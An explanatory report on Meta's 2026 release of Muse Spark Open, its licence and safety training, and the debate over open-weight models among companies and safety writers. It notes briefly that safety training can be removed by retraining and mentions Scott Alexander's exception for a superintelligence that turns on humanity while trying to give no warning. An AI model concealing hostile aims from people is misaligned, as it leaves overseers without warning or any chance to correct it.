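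It was the best American open-weight model by a wide margin, according to Lambert, who follows open models closely and whose publication had signed the July letter. Among Chinese models, he placed it above GLM-5.2, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than any comparable Western model except it and Beam, from the American start-up Reflection. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved.

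Muse Spark Open was further behind the best closed models, including Meta's own. Days earlier, Meta had introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert ranked on standard benchmarks just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and Wang referred to security and performance.

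Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called the release a conditional reversal. Anyone who builds a product on the model must display the words "Built with Muse". A company needs a separate licence above $20 million a month, a limit that applies to its whole business and not just to the product. The conditions also cover modified versions and the model's output, so a developer who trains another model on its answers may be bound by Meta's terms. The licence allows companies to use the model internally and for research. Lambert thought Meta would pursue only the most flagrant violations, but that an unusual licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

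According to the model's documentation, Meta gave it more safety training than the closed version so that it would resist misuse when someone ran it without outside guardrails. The extra training addresses an old weakness in Meta's case for open release, which had relied partly on filters that cloud companies would add. Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged the model, because it was less capable than Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released in September. Lambert thought it more likely that Meta had started from the older version 1.2, in which case the extra training had lowered the model's score by only one point on a widely used index of model ability.

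Based on its own tests, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met its thresholds for release. Someone who wants to misuse the model can still retrain it, as researchers did with Llama. Meta recommends adding further guardrails when building a product.

### Safety, cost and competition as explanations

Safety does not explain well why Meta stopped releasing its models openly. Meta withheld the first Muse Spark in April 2026 and published a later version in October. If the first was too dangerous to release, its successor probably was too. The main difference Meta pointed to was extra safety training, which people can remove. Safety may better explain why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, since that model is considerably more capable and Wang mentioned security. But Muse Wonder was also the model Meta could charge most for, so a company concerned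 only with revenue would have kept it closed too. Published results showing that Muse Wonder had crossed one of Meta's thresholds would help to distinguish the two motives.

Cost explains more of the retreat from open release. Once Meta had spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory and begun charging for its models, giving away the best one meant losing sales. The licence of Muse Spark Open fits this explanation, because it exempts small developers but requires negotiation from the companies most able to pay.

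Of the three, only competition accounts for both the retreat and the return. After Llama 4, Meta had no leading model to give away. It needed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and publishing each advance would have helped them and others keep pace. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were winning the developers Llama had once attracted. Fortune reported that in August Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open source as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

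He also wrote in the August essay that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI. A company that believes this will open a model only when it has something better to sell, as Meta did in October when it opened version 1.2 after releasing version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. In September, Meta had not decided whether to open 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. She noted that European law would give Meta little reason to do so, since the exemption for open-source models does not cover those that regulators consider a systemic risk.

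This reading is based on the order of events and Zuckerberg's public statements. He may also have been sincerely worried about superintelligence in 2025, but Meta's market position explains which models it published much better than his worry does.

### How the camps had changed

In 2023 Llama's best-known critics included the heads of closed laboratories, whom accelerationists suspected of wanting to outlaw free competition. By August 2026 OpenAI and Google had signed the same letter as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two of accelerationism's most prominent supporters in business. In Washington, the most serious threat to open weights came from officials worried about China. People in the industry now disagreed mainly about distillation, chips and testing, as the table shows.

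| Question | Signatories of the July letter | Zuckerberg | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning open weights | Opposed | Opposed, including limits on foreign open models | Does not advocate it |
| Distillation | A legitimate technique; use targeted laws against unlawful copying | People should be free to learn from anything they can observe | Stop it on an industrial scale |
| Chip exports to China | No position | Keep the controls | Keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments |
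| Testing before release | Test openly; base protections on demonstrated harm | Company directors approve criteria; government sees models early, with little delay | Require it for all sufficiently capable models |

There were also divisions within individual companies. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. OpenAI had just signed the letter defending open weights. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want to slow the most advanced research and still let people download older models.

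Safety organisations were less involved than their opponents assumed. In August, Scott Alexander, a writer long associated with the AI safety movement, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most of them had "remained quietly neutral", and that he knew of none that made open weights the centre of its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible, but regarded this as an unfortunate side effect. Three years earlier, Holly Elmore had led a protest about open weights outside Meta's office.

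Alexander himself was neutral. In 2016, when he imagined AI as a clever algorithm that anyone could copy and improve, he had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He worried less once it became clear that advanced AI needs enormous computing power, because someone with a free model can use it but cannot easily build a better one. He estimated that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to warn people and prepare.

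He expected criminals to misuse open models eventually but did not want safety advocates to use up their influence seeking a ban beforehand. He argued that governments seldom prepare for a disaster and often overreact after one, so politicians would act once a wave of hacking had cost billions of dollars. He pointed out that the median biological attack by people outside governments kills no one. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it made them 1,000 times as effective, so the first one might kill two people instead of one, which would be enough to cause a panic. He made an exception for a superintelligence that turned on humanity, because it would try to give no warning.

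Alexander himself identified the main weakness in this plan. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no attempt while one could still serve as a warning. If serious attempts come once every two years on average, and models take one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by 1,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance of no attempt during that year. He thought AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and hacking would alarm governments first. Either would improve the odds of a timely warning, though alarm about hacking might not lead to rules suited to biology.

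A ban after the first attack would also leave existing models in circulation. This is tolerable if the model that prompted the ban was only slightly dangerous, as Alexander expects, since the ban would still stop later, more dangerous ones. It would be a disaster if abilities jumped suddenly.

Amodei wanted tests before release because he feared that a defence against a new virus would come years too late. Aguirre wanted governments to pause all advanced AI development, open or closed, "before it's too late".

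For now, Alexander's approach would give supporters of open weights most of what they asked for in July, since they also wanted the government to respond to demonstrated harm. But he was less optimistic than Zuckerberg, who predicted that widely available AI would make computer systems more secure over time. Alexander said he would be shocked if the defenders managed to prevent even a small disaster, but he thought the possible benefits of open weights were large enough that "we owe them the chance to try."
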